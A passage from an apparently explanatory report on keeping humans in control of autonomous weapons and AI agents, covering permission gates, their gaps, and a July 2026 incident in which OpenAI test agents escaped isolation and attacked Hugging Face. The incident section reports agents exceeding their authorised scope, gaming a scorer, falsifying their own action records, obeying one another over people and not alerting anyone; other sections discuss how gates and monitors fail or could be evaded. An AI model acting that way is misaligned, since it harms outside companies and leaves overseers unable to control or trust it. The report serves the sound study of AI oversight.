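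The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the two sides may be closer on present practice than the dispute suggests. They disagree about who may rule out autonomous targeting in future. Since Directive 3000.09 bans no particular weapon, the contract could have set a stricter limit than the government's own policy. But a private company would then have decided how a government may use force, and commanders would have depended on a supplier that might object during an operation.

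The June memorandum favors the government. Contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and The Next Web notes that this applies even if the company has safety concerns. The boundary is clear, but if the developer is the first to discover that a model has become dangerous, waiting for federal approval adds to the time before anyone can switch it off. The developer would then be in a similar position to the Karlsruhe controllers.

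### Oktenli's gaps and remedies

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before the weapon acts. He identifies three gaps and proposes a remedy for each.

Late review fails the timing condition, and Oktenli warns that it turns supervision into "a formality the enemy can plan around". His remedy is a default of inaction, in which a system pauses before a high-stakes action and aborts unless authorisation arrives.

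He proposes requiring stricter approval as the stakes rise, to guard against steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. The system should also ask a person when its inputs become less trustworthy or when its proposed action does not match its own assessment of the situation.

This remedy seems weaker than the others. It would stop a dangerous sequence that ends in a strike, because the strike itself needs consent, but it might not stop one in which every step stays below the threshold, such as a series of small movements that reveals a unit's position. Catching that would require tracking the sequence, which a ranking of targets by importance doesn't do.

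An adversary can still persuade a model to abandon its restraint, so Oktenli puts the binding check outside the model, ideally in hardware that the system does not control. The check would not depend on knowing how the model works, so military units could use it with systems they buy but can't inspect. With the check in place, an enemy could not get permission to fire just by deceiving the model. But if the check relies on the same mistaken classification as the model, as a Patriot crew might have relied on its display, it may still authorise the wrong shot.

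His default of inaction also works only if inaction is safe. Over Überlingen, both aircraft were flying level at the same height when TCAS called for a manoeuvre, and they would have collided if they had waited for permission. A Patriot crew under missile attack faces the same problem, because the missile keeps coming while they wait.

### Whether waiting loses the fight

Many soldiers would object that an enemy who doesn't wait for permission will win. Giesea makes this argument in *Is human control over AI even possible?* using the fighter pilot John Boyd's theory that combat is a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that the side that completes it faster wins. The April targeting doctrine likewise says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

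The Pentagon is organising for that kind of war. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and said that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that says the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

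Oktenli accepts that slowing every system to human speed would give the enemy an advantage, but argues that commanders will not dare to use a system in a serious fight if they cannot limit what it does, so they need control to benefit from its speed. This argument is persuasive for routine actions, which his design allows at full speed, but less so for high-stakes shots, where his design requires the system to wait and a second's delay may matter most.

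For those shots, waiting is worthwhile only if:

> mistakes prevented × harm per mistake > attacks let through × harm per attack

Suppose slower approval in Iraq had prevented both mistaken shootdowns but let one of the nine missiles through. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on what the missile carried and where it landed, and the coalition feared chemical warheads. If 200 missiles had arrived and the same proportion had got through, about 22 would have landed, and few commanders would accept that to save two aircraft. The task force objected that crews were using procedures designed for a heavy missile attack in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

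A default of inaction also lets an enemy disable a weapon by jamming its radio link, because the weapon aborts whenever authorisation fails to arrive. Oktenli does not discuss this weakness. The 2012 directive already listed degraded communications among the causes of failure.

Commanders can avoid both the delay and the jamming by giving permission in advance. They might authorise a weapon to intercept ballistic missiles over one area for six hours and program a check on the weapon to block any other shot. They can take as long as they need to decide, because they do so before the fight, and the check works without a radio link. But nobody reconsiders the decision when an aircraft looks like a missile.

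### Clear authority and human priority

A boundary is clear if everyone involved can tell beforehand whose order counts. The cases support drawing clear boundaries, because a crew with seconds to act has no time to interpret contradictory rules, but they don't support always putting a person's order first. ICAO gave the machine more priority after Überlingen, while the Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control after Iraq, and both were probably right.

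The two systems differed in the quality of their information and the consequences of their mistakes. TCAS received altitude reports from the other aircraft and coordinated the two manoeuvres faster than the controller could. A false alarm from TCAS usually leads to an unnecessary climb. Patriot had poor information about which aircraft were friendly, and its mistakes killed people.

TCAS also takes priority only for vertical manoeuvres, and only until it announces "clear of conflict", when the crew return to the controller's instructions. People wrote that rule and can change it, so they keep authority over the arrangement even though it requires controllers to give way to TCAS. A military rule that let a weapon attack anything it classified as hostile, anywhere and indefinitely, would be just as clear but would leave people very little to decide.

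## Permission checks placed outside an AI agent

Limits that people set in advance control a fast machine only if something checks every action the machine takes against them. For AI agents, the main engineering proposal is to have a permission gate outside the agent do this checking. The essay *Governance at Machine Speed* explains that a gate can keep up because it only has to determine whether one action falls within existing limits, while the agent has to interpret a vague goal and plan for it.

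### The reference monitor

The idea comes from the security of shared computers. In 1972 James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. As *Governance at Machine Speed* recounts, the study defined a reference monitor, the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource. It has to meet three requirements:

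- Every attempt goes through it.
- The programs it governs cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and verify.

A check that covers only some routes leaves the others open, as happened with individual shares in the Flash Crash. A check inside the agent's own program can fail if the program fails. A check as complicated as the agent would be just as hard for people to trust.

Written instructions to an agent meet none of these requirements. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that telling an agent never to email customer data makes such an email less likely but does not block the email if the agent tries to send it.

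Ordinary access controls can block an AI agent's actions, but they are often too coarse. An agent chooses a payment's amount and recipient when it acts. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) note in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a network rule allowing an agent to reach the payments system doesn't determine which payments it may make.

### An order goes through the gate

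Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies. The agent may order only from approved suppliers and may spend at most $5,000 a day. Any order above $2,000 needs the purchasing manager's approval.

The agent decides to buy paper and sends the gate a request with fixed fields for the action, supplier, item and amount. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reduces every request to the actor, the action and its target. The gate therefore never has to interpret the model's prose.

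Next, the gate establishes who sent the request. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an identity service checks features that the running program can't set, such as where it runs, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. The gate uses that credential, not any name the agent supplies. It also checks a stop switch on every request, so an operator who revokes the agent's authority stops it at its next action.

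The gate also needs a record of what the owner has delegated to the agent, which is harder to provide when the agent works for months with nobody present. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that the owner sign a long-term permission that cannot authorise any action by itself. Before each period of work, the system uses this permission to issue a short-lived credential tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the owner tightens the rules, the new rules apply from the agent's next period of work.

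The gate then looks up the rules and reaches a verdict. Here are three requests from one day, assuming that the manager approves the second:

| Request | Amount | Day's total if placed | Supplier approved? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | $1,400 | $1,400 | Yes | Allow |
| Printer | $2,600 | $4,000 | Yes | Refer to the manager |
| Keyboards | $300 | $4,300 | No | Refuse |

The gate would also refuse a further $1,200 order from an approved supplier, because it would bring the day's total to $5,200.

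Rules from different people may conflict. AgentBound, a design by Kaul and colleagues, considers what the agent's credentials permit, what its owner wants, and what the receiving website declares about the action, such as whether anyone can reverse it, then applies the strictest resulting verdict. A person's approval satisfies a rule that calls for review but cannot overturn a refusal, so under this design the manager could approve the printer but not the keyboards.

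Finally, the gate records the decision. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each entry contains a code computed from earlier entries, so if someone later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Customers can export the record and check it with independent software. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator who controls both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history, and that only someone with an earlier export could show that it had changed. AgentBound's records also identify the exact rules in force at the time. If the company raises its order limit in May, an auditor can still check an April order against April's limit.

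These checks are binding only if an order can't go ahead without the gate's approval. In Oswal and Cadeddu's description, the decision returns to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". The company therefore has to keep the agent from accessing its means of payment and release them only for orders the gate has allowed.

### Harm built from permitted steps

Later that month, three employees each need a laptop that costs $1,600. A single order for $4,800 would go to the manager. But the employees ask at different times of day, so the agent places three orders with the same approved supplier. Each order is below $2,000 and the total is below $5,000, so the gate allows all three. The manager never sees the combined purchase, which is more than twice the approval limit.

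The company can respond with a rule that covers the whole sequence of orders, such as sending the manager any order that would bring a week's spending with one supplier above $2,000. The first laptop would still go through, but the second would bring the total to $3,200, so the manager would see both orders together after the company had spent $1,600 rather than $4,800. The rule also gives the manager more work, because two routine paper orders of $1,100 in one week would now trigger a review too.

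Kaptein and colleagues build their design around rules of this kind, which they call policies on paths. A path is the series of actions an agent has taken on a task. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak data. One of their rules calculates a score by dividing the level of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far by the highest level on the scale. If the most sensitive data it has read is level 3 on a scale that runs to 5, an email to an outsider scores 0.6. The same email scores 0 if the agent has read only level 0 data.

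The gate keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path each time. It can also pool information from several agents, so a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart could catch two agents that break the rule only in combination.

Each rule gives the probability, p, that the next action would break it. The gate combines these into the probability that the action would break at least one:

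> v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the email rule gives 0.6 and another rule gives 0.2, then v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Depending on the thresholds the company sets, the gate allows the action, pauses it for a correction or a person's approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

The formula is exact only if the rules are independent. Two rules that react to the same confidential file would count the danger twice. Many low scores can also add up to a high one. For example, 20 rules that each give 0.05 produce a v of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They also say that the software made by their company, Kyvvu, currently treats the scores as measures of seriousness, because nobody yet has enough data to turn them into probabilities.

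Someone also has to think of a harmful sequence of actions before writing a rule against it. That is easy for split purchases, because human employees split them too, but it will be harder for sequences that only a fast and tireless agent could carry out.

### What the 2026 designs have shown

Joshi and colleagues' design, AgenticRei, adds duties to the usual permissions and prohibitions. In one example, an agent that makes a large payment with the treasury's approval must report it to the authorities within 15 days, unless the customer is exempt. The gate can reliably impose this duty, but it can't make the agent fulfil it and can only track the deadline and raise an alarm.

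*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies external permission checks to robots. One component checks a movement before it starts, and a second monitors it afterwards, because a permitted movement can become dangerous if someone walks into the workspace.

| Design | What it enforces | Stage | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies on paths (Kaptein and colleagues) | Rules over sequences of actions and across agents | Framework, with a company product still in development | None |
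| AgenticRei (Joshi and colleagues) | Permissions, prohibitions, duties and waivers | Prototype with simulated credential checks | Under 10 milliseconds per decision on one computer (preliminary) |
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | The strictest of three sets of rules | Architecture and test design | None, with results promised later |
| Five primitives (Oswal and Cadeddu) | Identity, a check on each action, a stop switch and a signed record | Private pilots, with two of the five parts incomplete | None |
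| Runtime governance for robots (Qin and colleagues) | Checks before and during a movement, then recovery | Simulation | Stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3% of violations during movement |

Only Qin and colleagues measured how often a gate makes the right decision. In 1,000 simulated trials, their gate let 17 unauthorised actions through. None had bypassed the gate, since the logs showed that every action had passed both checks. A gate can therefore check every action and still allow some that it should block. The gate refused no legitimate actions, but the researchers attribute this to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation, and they expect some wrong refusals in real use.

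The 61.3% figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers set the probability that the monitoring component would detect a violation, and the average setting was 60%. At the maximum setting, the component detected 96.4% of violations, but the researchers expect high sensitivity to cause more false alarms. The component detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, partly because it checked for people only in the environment configured for sharing space with them.

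The speed measurements are more encouraging. Qin and colleagues' checks took 0.47 microseconds in simulation, though they estimate that messages inside a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. *Governance at Machine Speed* goes too far in claiming that a gate adds no delay, since Oswal and Cadeddu list a network trip, a rule evaluation and a write to the record before every action. But even at 10 milliseconds per check, an agent that takes ten actions a minute would lose only a tenth of a second per minute. A 30-second human review takes 3,000 times as long as one such check.

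Operators also need to know that a gate is working. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their own components, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while its status showed as ready. The status depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected component produces no errors. An operator could detect this failure in a gate by regularly submitting a harmless request that the gate should refuse.

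### Actions that no rule covers

Nobody can write a rule for everything an agent might try, so the usual answer is for the gate to refuse anything the rules don't expressly permit, or refer it to a person. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses unknown types of action and records them so that someone can decide whether to write rules for them. The record includes the names of the request's fields but not their contents, because nobody has yet worked out which fields are confidential.

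Broad rules help too. In AgenticRei, a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers genetic test results once someone classifies them as health information.

Refusing by default makes an agent less useful. Joshi and colleagues' payments example permits only payments that the treasury has approved, so the gate would refuse an ordinary small payment because no rule allows it. The example is deliberately minimal, and a real company would add the missing rule, but probably only after refusals had delayed some work. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a gate that blocks everything prevents all violations and all useful work.

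Referring unknown cases to people keeps agents more useful but takes reviewers' time. The company with 1,000 agents in the earlier example needed 5,000 reviewers to check every action. If rules settle 99.9% of the actions, ten a minute are left, which five reviewers can handle. If rules settle only 99%, the company needs 50 reviewers. Companies want agents partly to handle unfamiliar situations, which the rules are least likely to cover.

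If the gate itself breaks down, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every request, so every agent stops. They argue that a gate that let everything through when it failed would protect the company only while nothing was wrong. Refusing by default is right for purchasing, where a late order does little harm. Qin and colleagues chose the same default for robots but warn that stopping can cause failures when timing is critical.

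The purchasing agent also has to email suppliers. A gate can check the recipient and search the message for bank details, but it can't easily verify that the message is true. If the agent falsely tells an approved supplier that the company expects to buy 10,000 chairs next year, the supplier may hire staff to meet the order.

A gate can enforce a rule only if a breach shows at a definite point, and a misleading impression may not arise at any one point. The company could ask another AI model to judge the wording, but the check would then have the weaknesses of AI reviewers. Kaptein and colleagues also want rules that always give the same verdict on the same facts, and this check would no longer be such a rule. Fixed message templates would be safer, but an agent limited to them could hardly negotiate a price.

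**Actions outside the gate.** Kaptein et al. and Kaul et al. both say their designs assume that every action reaches the gate. This assumption is weakest for agents that write and run their own programs, because the gate may check only the request to run a program and none of the actions the program then takes. Kaptein et al. recommend restricting this ability or confining such programs to an environment where the gate can check each step.

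A company may also have agents it doesn't know about, since anyone who can use an AI service can create one. Oswal and Cadeddu have written software to search for these agents, but it does not yet run as part of their system.

### Approvals that people stop reading

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to assess a lot of information under time pressure may become "a rubber stamp". They give no data for this, and neither do the papers on the other designs. Qin and colleagues simulated human approval at random, so they showed that the gate waits for approval, but not that human reviewers would decide well.

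The purchasing example shows the danger. Suppose the manager receives 20 requests a day and one in 200 is bad. A bad request then arrives about once every ten working days. On most days, the manager could approve everything unread without doing harm, and would finish sooner.

Referring fewer cases and explaining each one better helps human reviewers. At Anthropic, about 50 cases a week reach a person, which is few enough to read properly, but only because software handles the rest.

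A tired manager may also ask for a higher limit. If the company raises it from $2,000 to $3,000, the manager is no longer asked to approve the printer. If the company later raises it to $5,000, the manager is asked to approve nothing, because the cap on daily spending already blocks anything larger. Joshi and colleagues call this pattern authority creep. People relax the limits on a cautious pilot one step at a time, until it has far more authority than anyone decided to give it.

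One proposed remedy is a rule that any increase in the limit on an agent's authority must be authorised and recorded. This makes gradual increases visible, but someone senior can still approve each one without considering the total.

The usual way to reduce referrals adds to the problem. *Governance at Machine Speed* proposes turning each human decision into a rule, so that similar cases no longer need a person. The essay compares this to courts, which rely on precedent instead of hiring ever more judges. But every new permission widens what the agent may do alone, and a decision that was sensible in one case may be wrong as a general rule. A company could give each new permission an end date, so that someone has to review it.

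### Agents that persuade people or find flaws in the gate

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not study the permission check and plan around it. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile. An agent with a long memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless.

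One suggestion is for the gate to simulate the agent's next few actions before allowing the current one. It is unclear whether the gate could do this without an AI model inside it. Adding a model would make the gate less predictable and much harder to verify, which would undermine one of Anderson's three requirements.

Even a perfect gate refers its hardest cases to people, and a sufficiently persuasive AI system could mislead those people. The gate cannot distinguish an approval based on a false explanation from one based on a true explanation. AgentBound's signed records can prove what the gate decided and under which rules, but not whether the person who approved the request understood it.

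The gate may also contain mistakes. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the gate, its signing keys or its store of rules. Keeping the gate small helps because people can examine all of its code and perhaps prove that it applies the rules correctly. The proof would not cover the rules themselves, the computer the gate runs on or the people who can change it. A system better than its supervisors at finding errors might find one they missed, and they have no reliable way to estimate that risk beforehand.

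A working gate can still limit the damage a misled person does. The purchasing manager can approve a large order but can't exceed the daily total, so an agent that persuades the manager could spend at most $5,000 a day. That protection disappears if the manager also controls the daily total. It also depends on the company being able to count the harm and survive it, which may not be possible if the agent is allowed to advise a government or a laboratory.

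## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had the right and the power to stop them the whole time, but it didn't find out what they had done until a week after the attack ended.

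Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information.

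METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning text it produced. Most were far too long for a person to read, so METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

### The task and its limits

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

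Two limits remained. The instructions told each agent to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Only the isolation could block an action, and it failed, partly because of previously unknown software flaws.

OpenAI offers its customers something closer to a permission gate, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, this model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI had not used it in the July tests.

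The test pushed agents towards cheating because some tasks had no solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board on an internal service, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

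### From the first warning to the shutdown

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and switch it off |
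| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives an agent confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
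| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, the system of language models that Hugging Face uses to sort its security signals flagged the compromise. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the first leak, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own part in the intrusion.

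Even two days was too slow to keep the data secret. An agent posted credentials for Hugging Face's systems to the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. Once an agent could run commands on one server, the group gained administrative access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, but it couldn't take back the private data and code that agents had already copied.

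The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, but this was not entirely because of limits that people enforced. METR describes an agent with a key it could have used to delete or restart Hugging Face's running servers. The agent decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but continued the intrusion.

The attack had also lost most of its force before Hugging Face ended it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but doesn't know which one or why.

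### Warnings that reached the wrong people

OpenAI's first warning came 46 days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Slow detection therefore explains only part of the delay.

The agents' activity triggered an alert on 27 June, a day after they had gained administrator access to the internal service. Staff correctly linked the alert to the test but decided to let the test continue. In a hacking test, an agent that probes a network may look like it is doing its assigned work, which makes it harder to tell when it has gone too far.

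OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how important the message board was, although another team had seen a similar board in May. Like the Karlsruhe controllers, that team had information but lacked the authority to act on it.

Staff responded much faster on 5 July. They switched off the compromised service the same day, replaced it with a clean copy and repaired the flaw they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day. Three hours later, an agent reached a public website by another route.

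The alert on 19 July shows how little time a responder may have. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. Staff began stopping the runs almost three hours later. Most of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened after the alert, even though a response of under six hours would be respectable against many human intruders.

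### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face concluded from its records that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that an agent inferred Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for answers online.

METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they broke into Hugging Face's systems hoping to find clues about how their scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag, so they held back from relying on the calculated flags.

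About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, but OpenAI was not running it. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

The two accounts overlap. METR had an AI system classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

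The transcripts contradict a July report by Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. METR found strong evidence that agents often described the activity as unintended. One clearly stated the limit of its authority, writing that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

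A few agents held back, including one that judged the activity malicious. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

No agent alerted a person. METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to do it, though none looked for one. A clearly labelled reporting channel would be easy to provide, but the transcripts don't show that agents would have used it.

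### Agents that took orders from each other

Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated it as a legitimate authority. They assigned work, named owners for shared tools, and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to control one another. One long-running agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others.

These rules occasionally limited what the agents actually did. An agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, using an account it had found on a hacked system. Another agent vetoed the message because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

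In another case, an agent announced a risky step and said it would proceed unless somebody objected. It allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and received none. The agents had recreated the weakness of having a human on the loop, which is that silence counts as consent.

In at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had also altered its own record to show a false result for a command. The cases METR found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and agents rarely discussed hiding from people. Still, the agents had altered evidence about themselves, which Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor is meant to prevent. METR can't rule out larger changes that left no trace.

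OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent gained extra powers over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's written rule against using other methods therefore conflicted with training that had sometimes rewarded them.

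### Detection delays in related incidents

OpenAI's agents also affected other systems in the weeks around the attack. The delays before anyone noticed varied widely.

| Unauthorised action | Start | Discovery | Who discovered it | Notice to the company affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the internal service OpenAI used for software packages | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | OpenAI | The service's developer, JFrog, on 6 July |
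| Use of an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud provider | 9 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Modal, by Hugging Face on 13 July |
| Use of an account at an unnamed company to store files | 9 July | By 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, separately | No date published |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | By OpenAI on 20 July |
| Second takeover of OpenAI's software package service | 13 July | After the alert on 19 July | OpenAI | JFrog, no date published |
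| Intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI | Not applicable |

OpenAI received an alert within a day of both the first takeover and the intrusion into its cloud systems, but did not recognise the second takeover for at least six days. It learned of the harm to others only while investigating a later intrusion into its own network. A developer's monitoring covers its own computers, so an outside victim may have to detect the attack itself. Hugging Face had the tools to do that, but many smaller organisations would not have them.

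Other developers have had related problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR's report on the intrusion also cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

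METR wants companies to track such incidents and have outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The terms of those investigations also matter. The period OpenAI set for METR's own review left out the warnings in May and the intrusion of 19 July, and the review's scope did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### Pauses and new monitoring

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the environment it used for such tests. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, but it had trouble finding every copy, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family.

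Stopping the agents also did not remove the keys and code left over from their attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access. An order to stop therefore has to cover files and passwords as well as running programs.

OpenAI is also extending a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning and actions. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and to page someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty would therefore be a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

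OpenAI says that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI did that analysis afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The system would also have to catch agents while they prepare, because an hour from alert to pause is more than twice the 26 minutes between the first leak and the posting of Hugging Face's credentials. Anthropic's monitor doesn't have that delay for the actions it blocks.

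Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing, as it usually did in July. METR found that the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. The reasoning of later models may not be as easy to read.

To make paused work safer to resume, OpenAI decided to review each workload separately, monitor it, and restrict its network access and instructions. It was also building tools to let staff halt every test of a given type at once and software to end a test if nobody answers an alert, both of which would have been useful on 19 July.

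### Security failure or early loss of control

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the incident as a familiar kind of security failure in which only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. It recommends isolating whatever runs code, limiting what each account can do and replacing passwords often.

OpenAI had given many agents the same password for a shared service, and its staff had received warnings. Ordinary measures worked once people used them. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, agents recorded that the credentials no longer worked, and some waited for access to return. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that agents resisted when staff shut them down, although METR did not examine the shutdown.

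A more worrying reading is that the incident was an early form of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one, in a post giving her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI concluded that its training had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report.

The intrusion was more than an ordinary security failure because OpenAI's own agents chose to attack another company, crossing a boundary they had recognised. About two days after OpenAI's repair, they escaped again through a flaw its engineers had not known about. If engineers repair flaws only after agents exploit them, they cannot prevent the first escape through each flaw, and any escape may harm another company.

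OpenAI reports that its standard product instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. As a crude estimate, a 100-fold reduction would have cut the number of attacking agents in July from 700 to seven. It might have prevented the attack altogether, because the agents relied heavily on one another. But a single agent found the credentials that hundreds of others could then use, so a low rate per agent is not very reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of them.

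Better engineering can go further, as OpenAI showed on 20 July by cutting off outside access completely. However, most agents are useful because they can reach software, websites and other people's systems. A company can isolate a hacking test without losing much, but a purchasing agent isolated in the same way would lose much of its value.

The loss-of-control reading is right about the behaviour, but the word "early" matters because OpenAI never lost the power to stop its agents. For nearly twelve days, from their return to the internet on 8 July until the shutdown began on 19 July, it did not know that it needed to stop them. This is Wiener's problem of missing feedback, and better monitoring can reduce it. Monitoring would help much less against agents that hid their reasoning or could prevent the shutdown, and the July agents had already begun to falsify their records.

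## The proof that containment of a superintelligence cannot be computed

The best-known argument that no design can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence is a mathematical proof, so better monitoring, which would have helped OpenAI in July 2026, does not answer it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first circulated the proof in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and concluded that containment is impossible in principle. In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), they limited the conclusion to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might still help.

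The proof correctly shows that no single program can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. This is a weaker result than either title suggests.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. But suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists and still don't know, so nobody can say whether the program would stop. Running it may not settle the question, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day.

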